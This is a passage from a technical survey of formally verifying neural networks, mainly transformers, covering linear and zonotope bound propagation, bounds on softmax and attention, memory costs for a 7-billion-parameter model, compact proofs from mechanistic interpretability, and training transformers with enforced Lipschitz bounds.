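The alterations are less reliable. Two people judged 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For robot questions that the chatbot model had rephrased, one judge found that the label still applied in 78% of cases and the other in 70%. Across all the pairs, they often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label. If a box includes a rephrasing to which the original label no longer applies, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

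## Linear bounds for transformers, and the memory they need

For each neuron, linear relaxation stores a lower and an upper bound on its value, both written as linear functions of the original input. If two neurons depend on the same input coordinate, the bounds for both contain that coordinate, so its effects can still cancel when a later layer combines the neurons. Interval bounds miss this cancellation because they don't record which inputs a neuron depends on.

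Most verifiers for transformers use linear relaxation or a similar method. They can certify small text classifiers for which interval bounds prove almost nothing. But the largest language transformer in the main studies has only about 14 million weights in its layers, and its certificates cover only very small changes to a single word.

### One line below and one above

A linear layer needs no approximation, because a linear function of linear functions is still linear. A ReLU does need one. If its input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

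λx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 3 it is 0.75(x + 1), which is exact at both ends and 0.75 too high at x = 0.

The choice of λ can decide whether a proof succeeds. In the section on exact verification, the proof for the margin max(0, x) − x + 0.5, with x between −1 and 1, split the ReLU into two cases. With λ = 1, the ReLU is at least x, so the x terms cancel and the margin is at least 0.5 without splitting. With λ = 0, the lower bound is 0.5 − x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1, so the proof fails.

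A common rule sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. In this example the areas are equal, so the rule doesn't help. α-CROWN instead adjusts every λ by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. The competition winner α,β-CROWN builds on this method.

CROWN, the basic method, works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron by its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative, so the result is still a lower bound. It then substitutes the formula of the linear layer before, and repeats both steps until only the inputs remain. The result has the form A·x + b. If each input coordinate may move by at most ε from its original value in x₀, the lowest possible value is

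A·x₀ + b − ε × (the sum of the absolute values of A's entries).

To draw the lines, CROWN needs l and u for every ReLU, so it must first run a similar backward pass for the neurons of every earlier layer. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021) gives the time to compute such bounds as depth² × width³, compared with depth × width² for intervals. For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, the first formula gives a value 10,000 times larger than the second.

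### Why attention is harder

An attention layer computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To score token j for token i, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. The softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights,

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …),

and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. In a plain ReLU network, a verifier only ever multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed one. In attention, the queries, keys, weights and values are all uncertain, and the layer multiplies them with each other.

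Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier that handles this. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d. Then x − a and y − c are both at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

The right-hand side is a plane, and it is exact when x or y is at its lowest value. Starting from b − x and d − y gives another valid plane,

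xy ≥ dx + by − bd,

which is exact when x or y is at its highest value. The text below calls them the low plane and the high plane. Upper bounds work the same way. Shi and colleagues showed that both planes have the smallest average gap that any plane can have, and used the low plane for every product.

Their verifier handles the softmax in steps: it bounds each exponential by two lines, adds up the bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and treats the final multiplication as another product. Each step adds some error, and the next step starts from those looser bounds.

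Attention also links every position in the text to every other, so a purely backward method has to compute coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues avoid this by expressing the bounds as functions of the altered words only and carrying them forward through the attention layers, then working backward through everything else. On a small Yelp model, this combination took 26 seconds and certified a radius of 0.946. The purely backward method took 140 seconds and certified 0.947, while a mostly forward method took 12 seconds and certified 0.599.

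### Moving a single word

In these experiments, the embedding of one word may move by up to a distance ε in any direction, while the other words stay fixed. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds, which the verifier finds by binary search. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers of width 256 on Yelp reviews and on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that would change the label if it replaced the original. The true radius must lie between the certified radius and the distance to that word. The table gives averages over ten test sentences, using straight-line distance.

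| Dataset | Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10^−7 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10^−10 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10^−4 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10^−7 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10^−10 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer shrinks the radius certified by interval bounds by a factor of 300 to 1,400. The radius certified by linear bounds shrinks much more slowly, but at three layers on Yelp it is only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. That distance hardly changes with depth, so the radius probably shrinks more because the bounds get looser than because the models get weaker.

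If two words may move at once, the radius for three layers falls to 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST, about half the one-word figures. Between layers, transformers normally divide each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, but Shi and colleagues removed this step because it loosens the bounds. They also left out large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

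This kind of certificate may guarantee little about texts, because a small ball around one word's embedding may contain no other word. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) acknowledge in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that this limits the practical value of such results, including their own. They suggest combining their verifier with regions that enclose real alternatives, such as the fitted boxes in the previous section.

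### Zonotopes

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that represents values as zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. An input that may vary by up to 0.1 around 0.5 becomes 0.5 + 0.1e₁. Neurons share noise terms, so if one neuron is e₁ + e₂ and another is e₁ − e₂, their sum is exactly 2e₁.

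Every nonlinear step adds a new noise term to cover its error, as *Cert-RNN* (2021) describes for recurrent networks. For example, a ReLU whose input x lies between −1 and 3 becomes 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375e, where 0.375e is the new noise term. This bounds the ReLU between two parallel lines. The noise terms accumulate from layer to layer, and DeepT reduces their number along the way to limit the resources they need. Ordinary zonotopes suit inputs whose coordinates vary independently, and DeepT extends them to regions defined by straight-line distance.

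Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. They also certified transformers against synonym attacks on long texts in which every word can change, the kind of guarantee interval bounds gave for smaller networks. Checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Later researchers disagree about how much DeepT improved on the linear bounds. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is more efficient than the method of Shi and colleagues but does not give better results. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *GaLileo* that DeepT was slower but certified larger radii. On Yelp models of width 128 with three layers, DeepT certified a radius of 0.194 in 24 seconds, against 0.137 in under 6 seconds for the linear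 bounds. With six layers, it certified 0.088 in 48 seconds, against 0.0056 in 27 seconds. With 12 layers, DeepT certified 0.025 in 112 seconds. These measurements are better evidence than the 2026 remark, and they suggest that DeepT's advantage in radius grows with depth.

### Bounding the softmax as a whole

GaLileo, a verifier by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the stepwise treatment of the softmax with a single plane. A token's weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises, so the weight is smallest and largest at known corners of the region of possible scores. GaLileo draws a plane through such a corner and computes the slope for each score separately, which requires only 2n cases for n tokens. An obvious extension of the older methods would need up to 3^n, or about 1.9 × 10^15 for 32 tokens.

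The certified radii were up to 3.24 times larger than those of Shi and colleagues, with gains in almost every comparison and similar running times. The gain was only 3% for a three-layer model of width 128 on SST. For a six-layer model of width 256 on Yelp, the radius rose from 0.0054 to 0.012.

However, the formula for the slopes does not always give a valid bound. Suppose a token's own score is 0 and two other scores each lie between 2 and 3. The token's weight is 0.063 if both are 2, 0.035 if one of them rises to 3, and 0.024 if both do. The formula subtracts the first drop, 0.028, once for each score, so its upper bound when both are 3 is 0.007, which is below the true weight of 0.024. A verifier that uses this bound is not sound, so unless GaLileo's software differs from the printed formula, its larger radii are not proven.

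Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve a narrower problem exactly. Their verifier first computes a range for each score and, for each token, the least its value can contribute to the margin. It then finds the smallest possible weighted average of these contributions. The minimum always occurs when the tokens with the lowest contributions have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest, so the verifier only has to find where to divide the list of tokens, sorted by contribution. For K tokens, this means checking K + 1 places instead of all 2^K combinations of highest and lowest scores.

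Suppose three tokens contribute 0, 1 and 3, and the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 4. If all three exponentials are 1, the weighted average is 4/3. Raising the first token's exponential to 4 gives (0 + 1 + 3)/6, or about 0.67. Raising the second as well increases the average to (0 + 4 + 3)/9, or about 0.78, so the minimum is about 0.67.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no valid method can produce a better bound from the same ranges and contributions alone. Any improvement has to use information that the ranges leave out, such as the fact that all the scores come from the same text and can't reach their worst values independently.

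The experiments used image classifiers with a single attention layer, not text models. One classifier distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 patches of each image. When every pixel could change by 0.03, the method certified 77.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. The improvement was smaller for a complete transformer block on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with changes of up to 0.02. That model classified 70.8% of the unaltered images correctly, and certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. On selected attention blocks, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and more than four minutes for branch and bound.

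### Choosing a plane for each product

The low and high planes have the same average gap, but one can be much better for a particular proof, depending on what the rest of the network does with the product. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the low plane is −x − y − 1 and the high plane is x + y − 1. Suppose the margin is xy + x + y, whose true minimum is −1. The low plane gives exactly −1, while the high plane gives 2x + 2y − 1, which can be as low as −5. For the margin xy − x − y, the results are reversed.

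Two groups published essentially the same remedy in 2026. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use a weighted mixture,

(1 − α) × low plane + α × high plane,

with a separate α for each product. They adjust these variables by gradient methods until the lower bound on the margin is positive or stops improving. Liu and colleagues arrive at the mixture by way of the ReLU. The higher of the two planes is always a valid bound, and it equals

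low plane + max(0, high plane − low plane).

This is not linear, so they replace the ReLU with its linear lower bound, which has slope α. Shi and colleagues' method is the special case in which every α is 0.

The gains depend on the number of layers. Huang and colleagues tested models with up to three layers and a width of 256. With three layers, the average radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. Testing one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 seconds for the older method, and each search for the largest radius tested about 15 radii.

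Liu and colleagues verified models with up to six layers and a width of 512. Their certified radii were close to those of the older method at one layer and, in the best case, 3.6 times as large at six. They also verified TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four layers, where the radii were 2.7 times as large in the best case. The search took an average of 974 seconds on the six-layer SST model, compared with 11 seconds for the older method, and 281 seconds on TinyBERT, compared with 4.

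They also tried using the area rule for ReLUs to choose one of the two planes for each product. This took 13 seconds on the six-layer SST model and gave radii up to 1.8 times as large, but in a few cases it did worse than the older method.

### How far the bounds reach

The largest language transformer in these studies has 12 layers, a width of 512 and about 14 million weights, excluding embeddings. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 500 times as large. Zhang and colleagues trained this transformer on SST and also ran Shi and colleagues' method, which avoids the doubtful softmax formula, on it. The table gives that method's average radius for one word and the time taken to compute it.

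| Layers | Width 128 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.328 (5.9 s) | 0.219 (6.5 s) |
| 6 | 0.083 (15.9 s) | 0.060 (19.2 s) |
| 12 | 0.0037 (53.8 s) | 0.0090 (71.4 s) |

Depth affects the radius much more than width does. Going from 3 to 12 layers divides the radius by 89 at width 128 and by 24 at width 512, while widening the 12-layer model from 128 to 512 increases it. The bounds are quick to compute for models of this size, but they certify very little.

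### Splitting a verifier across two processors

Much wider networks exceed the memory of a graphics processor. Besides the weights, a linear verifier stores coefficient matrices, which record how each neuron's bounds depend on an earlier layer or on the input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two methods from large-model training for dividing this data between two processors with 48 GB each.

Tensor parallelism splits every weight matrix and coefficient matrix between two processors, and each computes with its own half. The test network had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone took up about 4 GB. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one processor to 13.5 GB on each of two.

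In deeper networks, the processors would have to exchange data repeatedly to compute the range of each ReLU's input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds instead, which caused the loosening described in the previous section. The final bounds were still sound, but with six layers they moved by at least 750, so only a very large margin would stay positive.

Full sharding divides only the storage of the weights. Each processor keeps half of every weight matrix, assembles the whole matrix just before using it, and deletes the assembled copy afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% in networks at least 4,096 neurons wide. With eight layers of 4,096 neurons, it fell from 16.7 GB to 10.2 GB.

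A simple formula explains why the saving is less than half. If C coefficient matrices are in memory at the same time, one processor stores about (depth + C) × width² numbers. With full sharding over P processors, each one stores

(depth/P + 1 + C) × width².

Adding processors shrinks only the first term. The one assembled weight matrix and the coefficient matrices remain, however many processors there are.

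Weights matter even less once the verifier tunes its lines. In α-CROWN, every undecided ReLU has its own λ, and the best value depends on which quantity the verifier is bounding. Branch and bound multiplies the variables again, because each open case has its own set. Their number therefore grows with

neurons × quantities to bound × open cases.

In a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights took up 1.5 MB and these variables about 1.5 GB. With full sharding, peak memory on each processor rose slightly, from 1,537 MB to 1,541 MB. An image classifier with 95 MB of weights needed more than 4 GB for the variables. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the variables themselves between processors.

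The only transformer in their experiments was an image classifier with about 75,000 parameters. Its weights occupy 0.3 MB, but verification needed about 1 GB of memory on each processor.

### An estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model

The 7-billion-parameter model from the first section has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A text of 100 tokens enters it as 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 numbers, and each layer outputs the same amount. If any word may change, a dense matrix that links every input coordinate to every neuron of one layer has 409,600² entries, or about 1.7 × 10^11. In 32-bit numbers, this matrix takes up 671 GB, while the model's weights take up 28 GB. The verifier needs two such matrices, one for lower bounds and one for upper bounds.

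If only one word may change, the matrix has 4,096 columns instead of 409,600 and takes up 6.7 GB. This is why the one-word guarantees in the experiments above need much less memory.

A verifier can avoid storing the whole matrix by processing the neurons in batches. A batch of 1,000 neurons needs only 1.6 GB for its coefficients. Batching doesn't reduce the computation, though, because each neuron still needs its own pass back to the input. A pass through the whole model takes roughly as many operations as a forward pass, or 1.4 × 10^12. For the 409,600 neurons of the last layer, this comes to 5.7 × 10^17 operations. All 32 layers together take about 9.5 × 10^18, with shorter passes for the earlier layers. A processor that performs 10^15 operations per second would need 2.6 hours. This is an underestimate, because it counts only one bound per neuron and one set of neurons per layer, and leaves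 out the extra work inside attention.

Tuning the planes would take much more memory and time. With 100 tokens, each attention layer computes 100 × 100 × 4,096 products of queries and keys, and as many of attention weights and values, for a total of 82 million. Each product needs one α for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. Over 32 layers, that is 5.2 billion variables, or 21 GB, for every quantity that the verifier tunes separately. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tuning multiplied the running time by about 85 for the six-layer models. At that rate, the 2.6 hours would become nine days.

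A well-funded operator could afford this for a few important texts, but the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything. At width 512, going from 6 to 12 layers divided the one-word radius by almost seven, and this model has 32 layers.

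## Short proofs from an understanding of the network

Bound propagation treats all networks of the same design alike, whatever they have learned to do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead worked out which algorithm a particular network uses, then used that knowledge to shorten the proof. Researchers call this kind of reverse engineering mechanistic interpretability.

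These proofs also have a different specification, a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas the certificates in the previous sections concern one text and its variants. The bound is deterministic, even though accuracy is an average.

The networks receive K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4, which gives 64^4, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Each network is a transformer with a single attention layer, no ReLUs, a width of 32 and 8,320 parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 840,000 times as large. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

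### A verifier that does not trust the explanation

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general set-up. A verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Someone has to prove, once, that this bound is valid for any weights and any explanation. The complete proof consists of that argument and a record of the program's run on the particular network. The argument is short compared with the record, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs, and a compact proof is one that needs few operations.

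A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Suppose the explanation is that the network ignores the order of the numbers. The verifier computes how much the order could change the scores and subtracts the worst case. If the order matters a lot, the verifier returns a low guaranteed accuracy, perhaps 0%, which is true but useless.

Two programs can be written without any explanation of how the network works. One always returns 0%, and the other, the brute-force proof, runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy.

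### Two facts about the network

Gross and colleagues found that all 151 networks work in much the same way. The attention circuit gives larger numbers more weight. When a number increases by 1, its attention score rises by 1.24 on average, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the input (10, 50, 20, 30), the 50 gets about 50 billion times the weight of the 30. The output circuit then copies whatever receives attention, so 50 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers and a direct path that carries the last number past the attention layer both have little effect.

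The first shortened proof relies on attention computing a weighted average. If the largest number is 50 and the last is 30, then filling the remaining two places with either two 10s or two 20s will be at least as bad for the network as filling them with a 10 and a 20. The verifier therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst order for each. This leaves about 180,000 cases instead of 16.8 million, and the verifier can reuse most of its calculations from one case to the next.

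A still shorter proof considers only the largest number and the last one, and assumes the worst about the others. The network's preference for large numbers helps by limiting how much the others can favour a wrong answer. In one network that Gross and colleagues examined in detail, attending to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. A smaller number could typically favour a wrong answer by 43 points if it received as much attention. A number just below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so it could contribute about 13 points. The proof may then fail, because this could exceed the right answer's lead. A number four below the largest could contribute only 0.3 points.

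The table gives the cost and the average result for five proofs. The vocabulary size v is 64 and the width d is 32.

| Proof | Growth of the cost | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1) × K × d | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | v³ × K² | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | v² × (K² + d) | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Same, with attention scores approximated | v² × (K² + d) + v × d² | 2^22 | 67.5% |
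| Same, with a cheaper bound on the approximation error | v² × (K² + d) + v × d | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Its advantage grows with the length of the input. Going from 4 numbers to 10 multiplies the number of possible inputs by 69 billion, but the number of operations in the second proof by only about six.

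The last three proofs take about the same amount of computation here because the networks are small. With a vocabulary (v) of 50,257 and a width (d) of 4,096, the differences would be large: v³ is 1.3 × 10^14, v² × d is 1.0 × 10^13 and v × d is 2.1 × 10^8. But Gross and colleagues found no way to shorten the part of the proof that covers the output circuit, so all three still contain the term v² × d.

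The third proof also depends on a small algebraic trick. Two parts of the calculation involve the same number, and bounding them separately lets that number take two different values at once, much as interval bounds do. The trick moves the shared part from one into the other before bounding them. Without it, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

For measuring accuracy alone, sampling is a strong alternative to proof. If a network got 8 of 10,000 random inputs wrong, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.8%. The proofs offer certainty, but a bound of 95.3% still allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, so it doesn't rule out rare failures.

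### Errors that might add up

Gross and colleagues name "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle to shorter proofs. Suppose a score is the sum of a signal of 20 and noise from 100 terms, each either +0.5 or −0.5 in no discernible pattern. The noise terms mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 5 in either direction. Adding them all up would prove that the score is positive. A shorter proof uses only the fact that each term has size 0.5, so it must allow for all 100 being negative. Its lower bound on the score is therefore 20 − 50 = −30.

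The same thing happens in the attention circuit, which computes its scores by multiplying four matrices. The preference for larger numbers accounts for nearly all of the result. Once the verifier has separated out the main patterns, what remains of the four matrices looks like random noise. The verifier needs to know how much this remainder can change the difference between two attention scores. For one network, the answers were:

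| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them, then assume the worst | 5.7 |
| Assume the worst at every matrix | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

On this scale, increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. An error of 5.7 is therefore less than one step, but an error of 97 is about 14 steps, which is too large to prove which of two fairly close numbers gets more attention. Increasing the error from 5.7 to 97 lowered the proved accuracy of this network from 63.5% to 29.3%.

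When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the remainders with random values, the exact figure was about 1.3, not far from the real 1.85. This suggests that the errors stay small because they tend to cancel, as random numbers do. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up, but they haven't proved it.

All four matrices belong to a single layer. For matrices that resemble noise, each further multiplication widens the gap between the worst case and the typical case by a factor of roughly √d, which is 64 at a width of 4,096. Interval bounds also become looser with depth. The slides for a talk on the work, also titled *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), list growth that is exponential in the number of layers among the open problems.

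The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the research, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC proposes instead to assume there is no pattern until someone finds one, as mathematicians do when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. In the example with 100 noise terms, this approach would estimate their total at about 0.

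For the networks that output the largest number, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. But the estimates are not guarantees, because an undiscovered pattern could make one wrong. Unlike statistical guarantees, they also have no stated probability of error.

### Networks with ReLUs

Wu and colleagues extended the method to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

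Their verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. It then computes the idealised network's margin and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. The idealised network's symmetry makes its margin the same for every input, so one forward pass is enough to find it.

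The verifier took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The gap should widen for larger problems, because the verifier's computation grows with the square of the number of rearrangements instead of the cube. For 45 of 100 trained networks, it proved an accuracy of at least 95%. For about half it proved nothing, and the average accuracy it proved across all 100 was 50.4%.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and traced many of the failures to deviations from the explanation. Forty-five networks deviated in one of two specific ways, and the average bound among the other 55 was 91.7%. They also built a verifier from an earlier published explanation of the same kind of network, and it returned a bound of 0% every time. A better explanation can therefore give a nearly exact guarantee where a worse one gives none, although a bound may also be low because a good explanation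 was poorly translated into a proof.

These networks are still tiny. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that nobody knows how to extend compact proofs to much larger models while keeping the bounds informative.

### Would cheap AI-written proofs help?

Writing proofs about ordinary software has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who are listed first on the compact-proofs paper, also co-wrote the report.

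The proofs establish that test programs built from the libraries don't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions has some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction, which is negligible compared with the number of possible inputs.

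Proofs of this length can exist because code has structure. If a program checks that a message fits into a block of memory before copying it there, one argument covers every message. The programmer usually had such an argument in mind, and the AI has to find it and write it out in full. Nobody plans a neural network's weights this way. Training adjusts them until the answers are right, and a network can be right because thousands of small errors happen to cancel.

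AI could still help by looking for better explanations, writing verifiers based on them and proving that those verifiers are sound. But if the shortest proof for a network is almost as long as a brute-force proof, AI can't shorten it.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications, models and assumptions. For the software libraries, Claude could base the specifications on existing tests. The largest of four numbers is also easy to define, but "a harmless answer" is harder to define.

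A developer could also change the network so that a short proof exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks (training them further) to match their explanations. A closer match leaves less unexplained noise for the verifier to bound.

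## Language transformers trained with a limit on sensitivity

A developer can train a network so that its output never reacts strongly to a change in its input, instead of analysing a finished network. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this with language transformers of up to 145 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. For each transformer, they computed an upper bound on its sensitivity that holds for every possible text.

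### From sensitivity to a certified radius

A function f has the Lipschitz bound K if, for all inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × (distance between x and x′).

Suppose a sentiment classifier computes a single score and labels a review positive if the score is above zero. If the score is 3 and K is 2, any input at distance r scores at least 3 − 2r, so the label can't change while r is below 1.5. In general,

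certified radius = margin / K,

where the margin of a single score is its distance from zero. With several labels, one score can fall while another rises. For straight-line distance, the radius is then margin / (√2 × K), according to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

Once K is known, finding the margin takes only one forward pass. For the film review with 6^20 variants, the distance between two texts can be measured as the largest change in any word's embedding. If every synonym's embedding lies within 0.5 of the original word's, all the variants lie within the radius of 1.5, and one forward pass certifies the review against all of them.

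### Bounds multiply across layers

If one layer has the bound K₁ and the next has K₂, the two together have the bound K₁ × K₂. For a linear layer, the smallest valid bound is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU has the bound 1. Multiplying the spectral norms therefore gives a valid K for a plain ReLU network with very little computation. Finding the smallest valid K is NP-hard even for such networks, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*.

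The product can be far too large. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product rule gives 4, although the pair returns every vector unchanged. For 12 such pairs the rule gives 16.8 million, and the true value is still 1. The rule ignores the directions in which each layer stretches. (Orthogonal matrices, which preserve every vector's length, avoid this loss, and *LipNeXt* (2026) builds image classifiers from them.)

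### Why attention has no global bound

Kim and colleagues proved that no finite K holds for standard attention on all inputs. Their argument works even if each token's vector is a single number and the score between two tokens is the product of their numbers. Suppose three tokens are at 0, 10 and −10. For the token at 0, all the scores are 0, so attention weights the three tokens equally and outputs their average, 0. If that token moves to 0.1, its scores with the other two become 1 and −1. The weights shift towards the token at 10 and the output rises to about 5.8, which is about 58 times the change in the input.

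If the other tokens are at 100 and −100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 57.5, which is 5,750 times the change in the input. Spreading the tokens further apart raises this ratio without limit.

Attention has bounded sensitivity if its inputs stay within a fixed range. Transformers usually ensure this with layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. But this rescaling is very sensitive when a vector's entries are nearly equal, because it magnifies the small differences between them. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, bounds the sensitivity of layer normalisation by γ/√ε, where γ is the largest learned scale and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and ε = 10^−6, each normalisation contributes a factor of 1,000 to the network's bound.

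Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot products with squared distances between queries and keys. This version has a global bound on sensitivity, but only if queries and keys share a matrix. When changes are measured by Euclidean distance, the bound grows with the length of the text.

### A transformer with a finite bound

Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and kept standard attention. They measured the size of a vector by its RMS, the square root of the average of its squared entries, and the distance between two texts by how far the most-changed token moves. Their guarantee therefore covers changes to every word at once, whereas most of the linear bounds described earlier covered changes to only one.

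They limit each embedding to an RMS of 1. Inside the softmax, they divide the scores by the length d of the query vectors instead of the usual √d. With this change, attention has the bound

max(1, size of values × max(size of queries, size of keys)),

which is 1 as long as none of the sizes exceeds 1. The layer also divides its output by 3, because a change in its input reaches the output through the queries, the keys and the values.

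Residual connections need a change as well. A transformer normally adds each block's output to its input, x + block(x). Even if the block has a bound of 1, the sum can have a bound of 2, and 24 such steps give 2^24, or 16.8 million. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average,

(23/24) × x + (1/24) × block(x),

which has a bound of 1 whenever the block does.

They compute K in two passes through the network. The first pass uses the weight norms to find the largest size that the activations (the numbers passed between layers) can reach at each point. These sizes give a bound for each attention layer, and the second pass combines the bounds of all the layers.

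The paper's formula for the bound on a fully connected block looks slightly too small. These blocks use an activation function called GeLU, which the researchers divide by its steepest slope, 1.1289, so that its bound is 1. The printed formula for the whole block then divides by 1.1289 again. If their software does the same, the smallest bound reported below, just under 2, should be about 2.3.

### Keeping the weights small

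All of this depends on limiting the weight matrices during training. A matrix stretches space by fixed factors along a set of perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. (Newhouse and colleagues rescale the norm according to the matrix's shape, so that it describes changes in RMS.)

Training changes each matrix in many small steps, and an algorithm called an optimiser chooses them. With AdamW, the standard choice, a step can raise the spectral norm by an amount that nobody controls in advance. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes all the singular values of a step roughly equal, so a step adds no more than a known amount η to the norm. A hard limit then only has to undo a known amount of growth. Ordinary weight decay, which multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη at each step, is already enough. The norm w can't grow any further once

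w × (1 − λη) + η = w,

which happens at w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10.

Muon alone doesn't keep the weights small. *Musec* (2026) reports spectral norms of 300 to 400 in a GPT-style model trained with Muon at a high learning rate, and norms below 10 after adding a limit.

Newhouse and colleagues compared several ways to limit the singular values of a weight matrix. Spectral normalisation scales the whole matrix down, so with a limit of 10, singular values of 20, 10 and 1 become 10, 5 and 0.5. A cap would give 10, 10 and 1, but computing singular values exactly is slow. Their "spectral soft cap" approximates the cap by replacing each singular value x with x − αx³, and then each result y with y + αy³. This requires only matrix multiplications on the whole matrix. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7% and a singular value of 0.1 by only 0.0003%. They proved that a suitable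 α always offsets the largest possible Muon step.

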